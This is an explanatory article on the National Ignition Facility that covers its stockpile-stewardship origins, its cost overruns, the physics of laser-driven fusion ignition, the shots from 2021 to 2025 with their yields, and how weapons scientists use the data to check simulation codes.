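# The National Ignition Facility: Fusion Energy Research and Weapons Physics in One Machine

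## What is the National Ignition Facility, and why was it built?

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory runs in California, is the world's most energetic laser. It fills a building ten storeys high and as wide as three football fields. Its 192 beams meet on a target about a centimetre long and, in a few billionths of a second, deliver enough energy to crush a capsule of hydrogen fuel until the nuclei fuse. On 5 December 2022 one shot released more fusion energy than the laser had delivered to the target, a first for any fusion experiment. Livermore is one of three US nuclear weapons laboratories, and NIF's funding comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that runs the weapons programme.

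### Fusion, and how a laser can cause it

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, whereas fission, the process in today's nuclear power stations, splits heavy nuclei. The easiest fusion reaction to start on Earth uses two heavy forms of hydrogen: deuterium, whose nucleus has one proton and one neutron, and tritium, which has one proton and two neutrons. They fuse into a helium nucleus and a neutron, which together weigh about 0.4 per cent less than the deuterium and tritium did. The missing mass turns into energy, 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV) per reaction. An electronvolt is a unit for the energy of single particles, and burning one carbon atom releases about four of them. The neutron carries 14.1 MeV of the fusion energy and the helium nucleus carries the other 3.5.

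Physicists measure NIF's shots in megajoules (MJ). One megajoule is the energy of about 0.24 kg of TNT. Releasing that much energy takes about 350 million billion fusion reactions, which consume about three millionths of a gram of fuel. NIF's designers aimed for 1.8 MJ of laser light per shot, equivalent to less than half a kilogram of TNT or about half a kilowatt-hour of electricity. The laser is extraordinary because it delivers this modest amount of energy so quickly, at a peak power of 500 trillion watts. For comparison, a one-kiloton nuclear explosion, small for a modern arsenal, releases about 4.2 million MJ.

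Nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only if the fuel is very hot, dense enough for collisions to be frequent, and held together long enough for many of them to happen. One family of machines uses magnets to hold a thin, hot gas of charged particles in a ring-shaped vessel for a comparatively long time. NIF uses inertial confinement fusion, in which the fuel is extremely dense and burns in well under a billionth of a second. Energy from the laser heats the outer layer of the capsule, the layer blasts off, and the recoil drives the rest inward, much as exhaust drives a rocket. Only the fuel's own inertia holds it in place, so it has to burn before it flies apart.

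Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960, and Livermore began a laser-fusion project in 1962, according to the laboratory's magazine, *Science & Technology Review* (2009). John Nuckolls, the Livermore physicist who came up with the idea of laser fusion, described it for a wider audience in the journal *Nature* in 1972. He had expected to need about 1,000 joules of laser light, as Kim Budil, Livermore's present director, recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026). The laboratory was using two million joules when it succeeded. In the intervening decades, it had built a series of ever larger lasers and worked out why the estimate was too low.

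Modern nuclear warheads also get part of their energy from fusion.

### The end of testing and the start of stockpile stewardship

The United States set off 1,054 nuclear test explosions between 1945 and 1992, according to the official count in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Weapons designers relied on these tests to learn whether a new design worked, whether a suspected flaw mattered, and whether a manufacturing change had done any harm.

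By the early 1990s the Cold War was over and the demand for better warheads had dropped. The Soviet Union stopped testing in October 1990 and France in April 1992 (Congressional Research Service, 2002). Congress then attached a moratorium to an energy spending bill, which President George H. W. Bush signed on 2 October 1992. The moratorium ruled out tests before July 1993, put conditions on any that followed, and banned them altogether after September 1996 unless another country tested. The United States had carried out its most recent nuclear test, "Divider", nine days before Bush signed the bill. President Clinton extended the moratorium in July 1993, and in August 1995 he announced that he would seek a treaty against all nuclear tests, however small, along with six "safeguards" to preserve confidence in American weapons without testing (Medalia, 2006). On 24 September 1996 he signed the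 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions (Medalia, 2006).

The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and it has never entered into force. It now has 188 signatures, but nine of the states whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it, as Daryl Kimball told diplomats in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The American moratorium therefore does not rest on a treaty in force. Arguably it does not rest on a statute either, since the 1992 law lifts its own ban once a foreign state tests, and India and Pakistan both tested in 1998. It has lasted because successive presidents have kept to it. In the autumn of 2025, President Trump threatened to resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

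Stockpile stewardship was meant to make the end of nuclear testing acceptable to the people responsible for the weapons. In a 1993 directive, President Clinton told the Department of Energy to maintain the existing warheads, and vouch for them, without exploding any. Warhead materials change over the decades, and replacement parts are never quite identical to the originals. Under stewardship, the laboratories take warheads apart to look for defects and use computer simulations to work out whether a defect would matter. Rowberg (2001) explains in *The National Ignition Facility* that the simulations are the weak point, because programmers have to check that a code still describes a real weapon every time they change it. The main check had always been a nuclear test, and without tests they could only compare the code with laboratory experiments.

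NIF was meant to supply the experiments closest to the fusion part of a weapon. The Department of Energy expected the temperature and pressure in an igniting capsule to resemble those in a nuclear explosion, with a total energy at least a million times smaller. ("Ignition" here means, in practice, that fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers to the target.) Livermore arrived at a laser energy of 1.8 MJ partly by scaling up from its previous laser, Nova, and partly by scaling down from a secret series of experiments that had ignited larger capsules with X-rays from underground nuclear explosions, according to *Unresolved Issues Related to the National Ignition Facility*. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that opposed the project, wrote that critique before construction began.

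A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the plan and backed it, as much for its value in training and recruiting weapons scientists as for its data. Designers used to learn their trade by predicting the results of nuclear tests and then checking their predictions. The committee thought that predicting the results of NIF shots could test the next generation in a similar way, and that the laser would draw talented scientists into weapons work better than anything else in the stewardship programme. It called ignition likely but not guaranteed, and expected these benefits either way. It also acknowledged that past and present weapons experts disagreed about how far data from such a machine would apply to real warheads. In 2001, with construction well under way, congressional auditors found that the three weapons laboratories still disagreed about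 NIF's value.

Rowberg also warned that trouble at NIF could make it harder for the administration to win ratification of the test ban. The administration was asking senators to give up nuclear testing permanently, and NIF was one of the main things it could offer in exchange.

### Construction and cost

The Department of Energy first asked Congress for NIF in its budget for fiscal year 1996, putting the cost at $1.074 billion and promising completion in 2002. Workers broke ground on 29 May 1997 and lifted the 130-tonne target chamber into place on 17 June 1999. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Building NIF*, they used a giant crane that had earlier lowered nuclear weapons into their test shafts in Nevada. On 11 June 1999, the Secretary of Energy had said publicly that the project was on schedule and on budget. Project officials at Livermore had known since March that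 costs might rise substantially. They told the department's project staff in June, and the Secretary learned in August.

Rowberg summarises the findings of several reviews that followed. The laser had to be kept far cleaner during assembly than planned, because stray particles ruin the optics. Livermore had never managed an engineering project of this size and was slow to ask for outside help. It had set aside only 15 per cent for contingencies, and had let that reserve shrink to under 8 per cent with the work less than half done. It was also building the facility while essential research was unfinished. To save money, the designers had cut the number of beams from 240 to 192, which put more energy through each square centimetre of glass. At this intensity, small flaws in the final optics turned out to grow with every shot.

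How much the price rose depends on what one counts. These are the estimates in Rowberg's account:

| Estimate | Project alone | With related costs in the fusion programme |
|---|---|---|
| Budget request for 1996 | $1.07 billion | no figure |
| Budget request for 1998 | $1.20 billion | $2.03 billion |
| Revised plan, September 2000 | $2.25 billion | $3.45 billion |
| Auditors' count, on the 2000 figures | no figure | $4.08 billion |

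The auditors, from what was then the General Accounting Office, added $627 million for target research and support from other laboratories, which the department regarded as part of its general fusion programme. Like for like, the increase was about 70 per cent with related costs included and nearly 90 per cent without them. Physics Today's *LLNL's laser fusion facility complete, but will it work?* (2009) has the price nearly tripling, from $1.2 billion to $3.5 billion, because it makes the usual comparison between the project alone and the project plus related costs. Cochran and Paine had come closer than the government by a crude method. They multiplied the roughly $20 million that Livermore had spent on a single prototype beam by 192, which gave $3.8 billion before any savings from bulk production.

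NNSA certified the laser as complete on 31 March 2009, some six and a half years after the first target date.

The weapons budget still funds NIF. The Department of Energy's *LLNL FY 2027 Laboratory Tables* (2026) lists $433 million for inertial confinement fusion at Livermore in 2025 and a request for $579 million in 2027, including $84 million for an upgrade to raise the fusion energy of NIF's shots. The 2027 request is about 2 per cent of the $27.44 billion that the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* gives as NNSA's request for warhead work that year. The department funds civilian fusion research separately, through its Office of Science. That office's fusion programme had $790 million in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and in recent years most of its money has gone to three large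 projects, including ITER, an international magnetic fusion reactor under construction in France.

### Three missions and one machine

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has always had more than one purpose for NIF. *Missions*, a page from the laboratory's older website, lists three. The first is to keep the nuclear arsenal reliable without testing. The second is to help governments decide whether fusion has a future as a power source, by showing that ignition is possible. The third is basic science, since the laser can briefly reproduce conditions inside stars and giant planets. This field is called high-energy-density physics, the study of matter at pressures above about a million atmospheres.

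The three purposes have never had equal priority. In 2001 the House of Representatives acknowledged the other research that NIF could support but told the department to keep stockpile stewardship as its primary focus. Livermore planned to make up to 15 per cent of the laser's time available for basic science, according to the National Academies' *Plasma Science*. The laboratory runs NIF as a user facility open to outside researchers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Facility and Users* lists university researchers, companies and foreign scientists alongside the weapons laboratories and other federal agencies.

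A technology is dual-use if it serves both civilian and weapons purposes. A centrifuge, for example, can enrich uranium a little for power stations or a great deal for bombs, and an inspector can tell which by sampling the product. NIF is dual-use in a different way. Some of its experiments serve one group of users, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory schedules shots under separate headings such as national security applications and discovery science, but a single ignition shot can serve both purposes. A weapons physicist can use the measurements to check a code that simulates warheads, and an energy researcher can use the same measurements to judge how much more fusion a better target might produce.

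## How does NIF ignite fusion fuel, and what has it achieved?

In an ignition shot, NIF's laser heats a small metal can, X-rays from the can crush a diamond capsule, and the fuel inside the capsule burns for less than a tenth of a billionth of a second. The first campaign to attempt this ended in 2012 with yields (the fusion energy released per shot) about 400 times too small. In December 2022, a shot yielded 3.15 MJ from 2.05 MJ of laser light. In April 2025, another yielded 8.6 MJ, which was still the record a year later.

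### From laser pulse to implosion

According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025), a shot begins with a laser pulse of about a billionth of a joule. Optical fibres carry the pulse to 48 preamplifiers, which boost it to several joules. The light from each preamplifier then splits into four beams, 192 in all, and within a few millionths of a second the main amplifiers raise their combined energy to about 4 MJ. The last set of optics converts the light from infrared to ultraviolet, which loses about half the energy. Livermore accepts this loss because infrared light from an earlier laser, Shiva, produced fast electrons in the late 1970s that heated the fuel too early, and hot fuel is harder to compress.

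The beams enter the metal can, called a hohlraum, through a hole at each end and strike its inner wall. The wall heats to about 3 million degrees Celsius and fills the can with X-rays. Physicists call this indirect drive, whereas in direct drive the beams strike the fuel capsule itself. Turning the light into X-rays loses some energy but spreads the rest more evenly over the capsule. The beams enter at four angles. The "inner" beams reach the middle of the can and the "outer" beams strike nearer the ends, so the designers can even out the X-rays by adjusting the balance of power between the two groups.

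*Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb and colleagues, 2024), the main paper on the December 2022 shot, gives the target's dimensions. The hohlraum was a cylinder of gold-lined depleted uranium, 11.24 mm tall and 6.4 mm wide. A hollow diamond sphere about 2 mm across, with a wall about as thick as a human hair, hung at its centre between two plastic membranes 45 millionths of a millimetre thick. A layer of frozen deuterium and tritium, 0.065 mm thick and 220 micrograms in mass, lined the inside of the sphere, and a thin vapour of the same fuel filled the hollow centre. A little tungsten in the diamond blocked the most penetrating X-rays, which would otherwise have warmed the fuel too soon.

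As the X-rays blast off the outside of the diamond, the recoil presses on the remaining shell at about 100 million atmospheres, according to a talk summary from the Krell Institute, and accelerates it inward to between 380 and 400 kilometres per second. A weaker early part of the laser pulse sends a timed series of shocks through the shell and the fuel, which compress the fuel without heating it much. The laser then rises to full power, which was about 440 trillion watts in the 2022 shot. With a diamond capsule, the implosion takes seven or eight billionths of a second.

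When the fuel meets at the centre it stops, and its kinetic energy turns into heat. By then most of the fuel is a shell 1,000 to 2,000 times denser than at the start but still comparatively cold. The vapour inside it has become the hot spot, a tiny region at 45 to 70 million degrees where fusion begins.

### Ignition as a balance of heating and losses

Nearly all the neutrons from the hot spot fly straight out. The helium nuclei, or alpha particles, carry electric charge, so they collide with the particles around them and leave their 3.5 MeV of energy in the fuel. This self-heating has to exceed the energy the hot fuel loses by giving off X-rays, conducting heat into the colder fuel around it, and expanding.

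The most basic comparison is between self-heating and X-rays. If each cubic centimetre of the hot spot contains *n* fuel nuclei, half of them deuterium and half tritium, then per cubic centimetre and per second:

self-heating = ¼ × *n*² × *R*(*T*) × 3.5 MeV

X-ray loss = *C* × *n*² × √*T*

Here *T* is the temperature, *R*(*T*) measures how readily the nuclei react at that temperature, and *C* is a constant. The rates of energy gain and loss both grow with the square of the density, so density cancels out and only temperature matters. Doubling the temperature from 58 to 116 million degrees makes *R* roughly eight times larger, but √*T* only 1.4 times larger. Below a certain temperature, the fuel therefore loses more energy than it gains, however dense it is. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues put this threshold at about 50 million degrees for a clean implosion, in which no capsule material contaminates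 the fuel.

The hot spot has to be thick enough to stop the helium nuclei before they escape. This thickness is measured as areal density, which is density multiplied by the distance from the centre to the edge. In the December 2022 shot, the hot spot had an areal density of 0.44 grams per square centimetre. Together with the volume the team measured, this implies a ball about 0.13 mm across with a density of some 65 grams per cubic centimetre, nearly six times that of lead. The inertia of the colder fuel and remaining diamond around the hot spot holds it together for longer.

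John Lawson, a British engineer, combined density and time in a criterion for fusion in 1957. The version that Abu-Shawareb and colleagues use multiplies the peak pressure of the hot spot by the time for which it stays together, and then by a factor that depends on temperature and contamination. The fuel ignites if the result is greater than one. The team infers the pressure from other measurements and uses the duration of the burn as a stand-in for the confinement time. Three shots from their data show how the fuel behaves on either side of the threshold:

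| | February 2021 | August 2021 | December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (million °C) | 66 | 126 | 152 |
| Peak pressure (billion atmospheres) | 300 | 550 | 600 |
| Duration of burn (trillionths of a second) | 137 | 89 | 75 |
| Pressure × duration (atmosphere-seconds) | 41 | 49 | 45 |
| Lawson ratio (ignition above 1) | 0.32–0.36 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Share of fuel burned | 0.24% | 1.8% | 4.3% |
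| Yield (MJ) | 0.17 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

Pressure multiplied by time hardly differs between the three, while the temperature more than doubles, as one would expect of a runaway process. Once self-heating exceeds the losses, the temperature rises, which speeds up the reactions and raises the temperature further. The burn then spreads from the hot spot into the dense fuel around it. It ends when the pressure blows the fuel apart, after the radius of the burning region has grown by about 40 per cent. In the 2022 shot, more than 95 per cent of the fuel did not burn.

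The date of NIF's first ignition depends on the definition. The August 2021 shot met Lawson's criterion but released less energy than the laser had delivered. In 1997, a National Academies committee chose a stricter test for NIF, a target gain above one, which means that the fusion yield exceeds the laser energy delivered to the target. Livermore uses this test and counts its ignitions from December 2022. *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026), a paper on the physics of dense matter, dates ignition to August 2021 and a target gain above one to December 2022.

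### Why small flaws stop ignition

An ignition capsule has to shrink to about one-thirtieth of its original radius while staying nearly round, like a football shrinking to the size of a pea. According to the Krell Institute's summary, the pressure on the capsule's surface must be uniform to within about 1 per cent.

If the X-rays push harder on one side than on the other, the hot spot drifts sideways, and some of the implosion's energy remains as motion instead of becoming heat. If they push harder at the top and bottom than around the middle, the hot spot flattens into a pancake. In both cases the dense shell becomes uneven in thickness and holds the hot spot together less well. The unevenness can come from the laser or the capsule. In 2022 the thickness of the capsule wall varied by less than 0.25 per cent.

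Mixing is a separate problem. When a light fluid pushes on a heavy one, any ripple on the boundary between them grows, an effect called the Rayleigh-Taylor instability. It happens on the outside of the capsule, where hot, thin gas drives the dense shell inward, and again on the inside, where the hot spot stops the dense fuel. The ripples start from pits in the diamond, hidden voids, the membranes that hold the capsule and the narrow tube that fills it with fuel. If they grow large enough, they carry carbon and tungsten into the hot spot. A carbon nucleus has six times the charge of a hydrogen nucleus and makes the electrons around it radiate about 36 times as strongly. This contamination raises *C* in the balance above, so the fuel needs a higher temperature to ignite.

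These flaws matter so much because fusion ignition depends on runaway heating. A slightly cooler hot spot lowers the yield only slightly when a shot is far below the threshold, but near the threshold it can decide whether the burn spreads at all. In five shots closely resembling the one in August 2021, asymmetry cut the yield by as much as a factor of about two, and mixing cut it by as much as a factor of about five.

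The causes of the differences in yield between shots seem to be known. *The impact of low-mode symmetry on inertial fusion energy output*, published in 2024, analysed the two campaigns that had come closest to ignition. Corrections for sideways drift, flattening and contamination accounted for the differences within measurement error, which suggests that no other large effect was spoiling shots at random.

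### A decade below the threshold

Livermore's first attempt, the National Ignition Campaign, ran from 2009 to 2012. Its designers wanted the fuel to be as dense as possible, so they kept the early part of the laser pulse very weak to heat the fuel as little as possible. They expected a fusion yield of more than 1 MJ. Slides by Hurricane (2024), one of Livermore's senior fusion physicists, report a yield of about 2.5 kilojoules (kJ), or 0.0025 MJ.

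Rosen (2014), who had designed targets for Livermore since the 1970s, described two problems. When the team pushed the implosions to higher speeds, the capsule, then made of plastic, mixed into the hot spot and ruined its performance. The other problem was in the hohlraum. Plastic capsules needed a long laser pulse, so the designers had filled the hohlraum with fairly dense gas to stop its wall from expanding into the path of the beams during the pulse. More than 16 per cent of the laser energy went into unwanted interactions with the resulting plasma. These interactions weakened the X-rays, made their symmetry hard to control and produced fast electrons of the kind that had caused problems at Shiva.

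By 2014 the NIF team had switched to implosions that compressed the fuel less but were more stable, which improved implosion quality tenfold. Target gain was still only 0.015, but for the first time the fuel released more energy than the implosion had put into it.

From 2014 onwards, two changes removed much of the trouble with the hohlraum. Thinner gas inside it nearly eliminated the fast electrons and one of the main ways the plasma scattered light, and delivered 15 per cent more energy to the capsule. Diamond also replaced plastic as the capsule material. Diamond is denser, so a thinner shell has the same mass, and the implosion takes about half as long, which gives the hohlraum wall less time to expand into the beams. *NIF achieves record double fusion yield* (2018), an announcement from Livermore, reported a yield of 54 kJ from 1.9 × 10¹⁶ neutrons. This was higher than any earlier yield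 but still only about 3 per cent of the laser energy.

Theory suggested that a capsule 10 to 20 per cent wider could more than double the yield, provided it imploded as fast and as evenly as the smaller one. Early in 2021, yields from these larger capsules reached 170 kJ. The fuel had become a "burning plasma", which *Burning plasma achieved in inertial fusion* defines as a plasma heated mainly by its own fusion reactions. This falls short of ignition because the plasma can still lose energy faster than it is heated.

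On 8 August 2021 the yield jumped to about 1.3 MJ. This was about eight times the yield of the shots in early 2021 and, according to World Nuclear News' *Laser fusion approaches the milestone of ignition*, 25 times the record of January 2018. Several changes contributed. Livermore had narrowed the tube that fills the capsule from 5 to 2 thousandths of a millimetre, moved three windows in the hohlraum that were making the X-rays uneven, and obtained capsules with about a tenth as many pits and voids as before. It had also shrunk the holes where the beams enter from 3.65 to 3.1 mm. X-rays leak out through these holes, so smaller ones trap more heat, and the designers used the energy saved to keep the laser on for longer.

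### What changed between 2021 and 2022

Livermore could not repeat the result at first. Follow-up shots gave between 30 and 50 per cent of the August yield, according to Kritcher, Zylstra and colleagues (2024) in *Design of the first fusion experiment to achieve target energy gain*. They attribute the lower yields to poorer capsules and uneven X-rays. The August shot had used a good capsule and succeeded by a small margin, and the designers set out to widen that margin in the next version.

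The NIF team first raised the laser's energy from 1.92 to 2.05 MJ by lengthening the pulse by 0.3 billionths of a second. They left the peak power at about 440 trillion watts because more would have damaged the optics. The increase in energy was possible only because engineers had put new silica shields in 128 of the beams and metal shields in the target chamber to keep debris away from the more expensive optics.

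Kritcher and colleagues calculate that the extra laser energy from the longer pulse would have added only about 3 kJ to the implosion with the old capsule, but about 20 kJ with a capsule wall some 6 thousandths of a millimetre thicker. The thicker wall also leaves more material around the fuel at peak compression, which holds the fuel together for longer. The designers expected total areal density to rise by 15 to 20 per cent. However, the thicker wall made the capsule heavier and slower, and beyond a certain thickness it would not have moved fast enough to ignite the fuel.

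A longer pulse gives the hohlraum wall more time to expand and block the inner beams, which had been a problem before. Energy can pass between beams where they cross if their wavelengths differ slightly. By increasing the wavelength difference from 1.8 to 2.75 ten-billionths of a metre, the team moved more energy from the outer beams to the inner ones and restored the balance.

The first test, on 19 September 2022, yielded 1.2 MJ. The hot spot was flattened, partly because the team had limited the wavelength change to protect the laser. After adjusting their simulations to match this result, the designers predicted that a rounder implosion would yield at least two and a half times as much. A separate statistical model, trained on earlier NIF shots, predicted an average yield of about 2.5 MJ and a chance of ignition 14 times that of the August 2021 design. These were the first forecasts in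 which a NIF shot had a substantial chance of breaking even.

The December capsule had fewer surface pits than the August 2021 capsule (70 against 269) but far more specks of tungsten-rich material inside its wall (more than 400 against 15). It ignited despite the specks, which supports the designers' view that the extra margin accounted for the success. On 30 July 2023, a cleaner capsule yielded 3.88 MJ with the same laser energy. Some of that improvement may have come from its wall, which was thicker still by about a thousandth of a millimetre.

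### The energy accounts of 5 December 2022

The laser delivered 2.05 MJ to the target and the fusion reactions released 3.15 MJ, so the target gain was 3.15 ÷ 2.05, or 1.54.

Livermore calculates the fusion energy from the number of neutrons produced. The team counts them using a spectrometer and pieces of zirconium that become radioactive when neutrons strike them, then corrects for neutrons that lost energy on their way out through the fuel. The count was 1.12 × 10¹⁸, with an uncertainty of about 5 per cent. Each reaction produces one neutron and releases 17.6 MeV, or 2.82 × 10⁻¹² joules, so the fusion energy was 3.15 MJ, from about 9 micrograms of burned fuel. The burst also reheated the hohlraum, and a second estimate based on X-rays from the hot metal agreed.

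These reactions were so brief that their average power was more than 30 quadrillion watts, based on the figures in Kritcher (2023), *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF*. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts.

Gain looks very different depending on where one starts counting. A set of slides by Hurricane distinguishes several measures, and the following table combines them with the gains that Abu-Shawareb and colleagues report:

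| Energy put in | Amount (MJ) | Fusion energy ÷ energy in |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the laser | 300–400 | about 0.01 |
| Laser light delivered to the target | 2.05 | 1.54 |
| X-rays absorbed by the capsule | about 0.26 | 12 |
| Work done on the fuel by the implosion | about 0.018 | 173 |

Less than 1 per cent of the laser light's energy ended up as work on the fuel. The fuel released well over a hundred times the energy of that work, but this was only just enough to match the energy of the laser light.

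The top row is the one that matters for electricity. The laser draws at least 300 MJ from the grid to charge its capacitors, so the shot returned about 1 per cent of that energy. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues say that the facility typically consumes 100 times the energy of the laser light, which would be about 205 MJ. *Affordable, manageable, practical, and scalable (AMPS) high-yield and high-gain inertial fusion* (2025), which sets out the plans of the company Pacific Fusion, gives NIF a whole-facility gain of 0.016. On any of these figures, NIF was far from producing net energy. Its builders chose the laser and the target to maximise the chance of ignition, not to produce net energy.

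### Higher yields since 2022

Three more shots ignited in 2023. One, on 8 October, needed only 1.9 MJ of laser light (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2024). Another, on 30 October, was the first ignition shot with 2.2 MJ, well above the 1.8 MJ that NIF's designers had planned for. Success was still not routine, since an attempt in September 2023 only just broke even. The table lists nine of the ignition shots up to October 2025, omitting one from November 2024. The laser energies of the last two are not public.

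| Date | Laser energy (MJ) | Yield (MJ) | Target gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.54 |
| 30 July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.9 |
| 8 October 2023 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 30 October 2023 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| 23 February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| 7 April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.13 |
| June 2025 | – | 2.4 | – |
| 1 October 2025 | – | 3.6 | – |

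More laser energy helped to raise the yield to 5.2 MJ, but the two shots with the highest gains used less energy and a new kind of capsule. Earlier capsules contained tungsten in a distinct buried layer, and simulations suggested that its edges were starting points for mixing. In the new capsules, the concentration of tungsten rises and falls gradually. Livermore's first shot with this change yielded 30 per cent more than a repeat of the December 2022 design. NIF's director says in *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) that the new capsules seem to tolerate mixing better and are now the preferred choice for most of the fusion campaigns.

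The record shot of April 2025 used the same design as the February shot but yielded 8.6 MJ instead of 5.0 MJ, a 70 per cent increase. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory attributes the difference to a better capsule and more accurate delivery of the laser light. The threshold effect that spoiled the repeats of 2021 evidently still operates at higher yields, though poor shots now tend to yield a few megajoules rather than a fraction of one. The record shot burned nearly 12 per cent of its fuel and released energy equal to perhaps 3 per cent of the electricity the laser had used.

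Later shots in 2025 were designed mainly to use ignition for other research, not to produce a high yield. In June, a team led by Los Alamos National Laboratory, another of the weapons laboratories, cut windows in the hohlraum to let X-rays out for experiments on materials. Windows leak energy and can upset the symmetry, and either effect could have prevented ignition (Buntz, 2025, *Scientists create a 'window' into the heart of a star*). The target still yielded 2.4 MJ. The October shot exposed samples of weapons-grade plutonium to the neutrons.

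Livermore had counted eight ignitions by late May 2025, so these two make ten. OKDIARIO, a Spanish news outlet, also gives a total of ten for 1 October. As of April 2026, NIF was still the only facility to have ignited fusion fuel, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Advance Laser Upgrade for Nuclear Stockpile* (2026).

### Damaged optics and a planned upgrade

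NIF began 2026 with its maximum laser energy lowered from 2.2 to 1.9 MJ, less than some of its earlier ignition shots had used. Livermore made the reduction because debris had been damaging the final optics, most of all in 32 of the 192 beams. The laboratory's annual report for 2025 calls this a precaution, but in February 2026 Brunton told the scientists who use NIF that the risk of excessive damage had become real, and that delays in refurbishment funding had kept Livermore from dealing with it in time.

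To make the repair, Livermore removes the one-ton modules that hold the final optics and refurbishes them one by one. In February it was halfway through refurbishing the worst 32. Brunton expected to return to 2.05 MJ from about July 2026 and to consider 2.2 MJ in the following fiscal year, depending on the damage. The other 160 modules would take a few more years. Ignition is still possible at the 1.9 MJ limit, as the shot of 8 October 2023 had shown, but there is less margin for a flawed capsule.

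Livermore also plans to raise the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 to 2.6 MJ through the Enhanced Yield Capability project, mainly by putting more laser glass into amplifier slots that the builders left empty. The Department of Energy recognised the need for the upgrade in September 2024. In April 2026 NNSA approved the conceptual design, a stage known as Critical Decision 1. Brunton expects the upgraded laser to start operating in 2032 and to produce yields above 30 MJ.

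A yield of 30 MJ would be three and a half times the present record, from less than a fifth more laser energy than the old maximum. Yield can plausibly rise this steeply near a threshold, and NIF's results since 2021 have followed the same pattern. The step would still be large. A capsule like that of 2022 holds 220 micrograms of fuel, which would release about 74 MJ if it all burned. Reaching 30 MJ would therefore mean burning two fifths of the fuel, and the most NIF has managed so far is 12 per cent. Designers can reduce the required share by using the extra laser energy to drive larger capsules with more fuel.

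The forecast relies on simulations, which have an uneven record. They greatly overestimated performance in the first campaign and, according to Kritcher and colleagues, were wrong again about later designs intended to compress the fuel more. The prediction for December 2022 was much better, but the designers could correct it using a very similar shot from September. They will have no such shot at 2.6 MJ until the upgrade is running, and Brunton's date of 2032 depends on funding arriving on time.

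## What do weapons scientists learn from these experiments?

Weapons scientists use NIF mainly to check the computer codes they use to judge whether a warhead would still work. A typical shot measures one physical property, such as how much a metal compresses or how strongly it absorbs X-rays, under conditions that previously occurred on Earth only in nuclear explosions. Since achieving ignition, Livermore has also used the laser to produce neutrons, and in October 2025 it exposed plutonium from two warhead cores to them. None of these experiments shows directly that a warhead works, and experienced weapons scientists disagree about how much to trust the codes.

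### From a laser shot to a judgement about a warhead

According to NNSA, a nuclear weapon releases more than 99 per cent of its energy while its materials are at pressures above a million atmospheres. Engineering handbooks don't cover how metals behave at such pressures, and theory alone cannot reliably predict it for most metals. A weapons code therefore relies on approximate models of each material. It divides the warhead into small cells and uses the models to calculate how each cell changes over many tiny time steps during the explosion. If a model is wrong, the error carries through the whole calculation.

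The models have to supply properties such as opacity, a measure of how strongly a material absorbs X-rays. Heavy elements are especially difficult because their many electrons can be arranged in a huge number of ways. Hammer, Dyson and colleagues (1996), in *Inertial Confinement Fusion (ICF) Review*, describe a test of one opacity model on Nova, NIF's predecessor. They were writing for JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government.

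The experimenters put a sample inside a hohlraum and heated it with the laser to several hundred thousand degrees. They aimed a separate beam at another target to create a small, bright source of X-rays, and recorded how much of each wavelength came through the sample. A standard formula connects this measurement to the opacity:

fraction of X-rays transmitted = e^(−*κ* × *ρ* × *x*)

Here *κ* is the opacity, *ρ* the density and *x* the thickness of the sample. If half the X-rays at some wavelength get through, *κ* × *ρ* × *x* is 0.69. The experimenters know how much material lies in the path of the X-rays, so they can work out *κ*. They can get the temperature from the same spectrum, because its shape depends strongly on how hot the sample is.

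The measured spectrum agreed very well with the model. But Hammer and colleagues warned that applying the model to a nuclear weapon was still a substantial extrapolation, and that only an igniting NIF would allow tests under conditions close to those in a weapon. Thirty years later, good opacity data are still scarce. NIF has a new spectrometer that records how the spectrum changes during a shot. Brunton reports that physicists are using NIF to check unexpected results from the Z machine in New Mexico, which creates extreme conditions with a very large pulse of electric current.

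The codes also have to reproduce the results of past nuclear tests. In the testing era, designers had to adjust a code to match each test, and sometimes needed different adjustments for two tests of the same family of designs, according to *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller, 2025). George Miller designed warheads at Livermore in the 1970s and directed the laboratory from 2006 to 2012. He writes that today's codes can match broad categories of warheads with few adjustments, although no single approach yet describes every past test.

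An adjusted code can give the right answer for the wrong reason. From the 1960s, Livermore's simulations made it look as if nuclear tests broke the law of conservation of energy. Designers worked around this for decades, and finding the cause became urgent only in 1992, when they could no longer use new tests to correct their codes. Miller credits the solution to better theory, better simulations and experiments that confirmed them, but the details remain secret.

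The last step is a human judgement. For each suspected problem, the laboratories compare the margin (how far the warhead is from failing) with the uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose a component has to deliver 100 units of energy, and the code predicts that an aged one will deliver 130, give or take 10. The margin is 30, three times the uncertainty, so the designers could probably accept the ageing. If the uncertainty were 40, they could not. A NIF experiment that reduces the uncertainty can therefore be valuable even if the prediction stays at 130.

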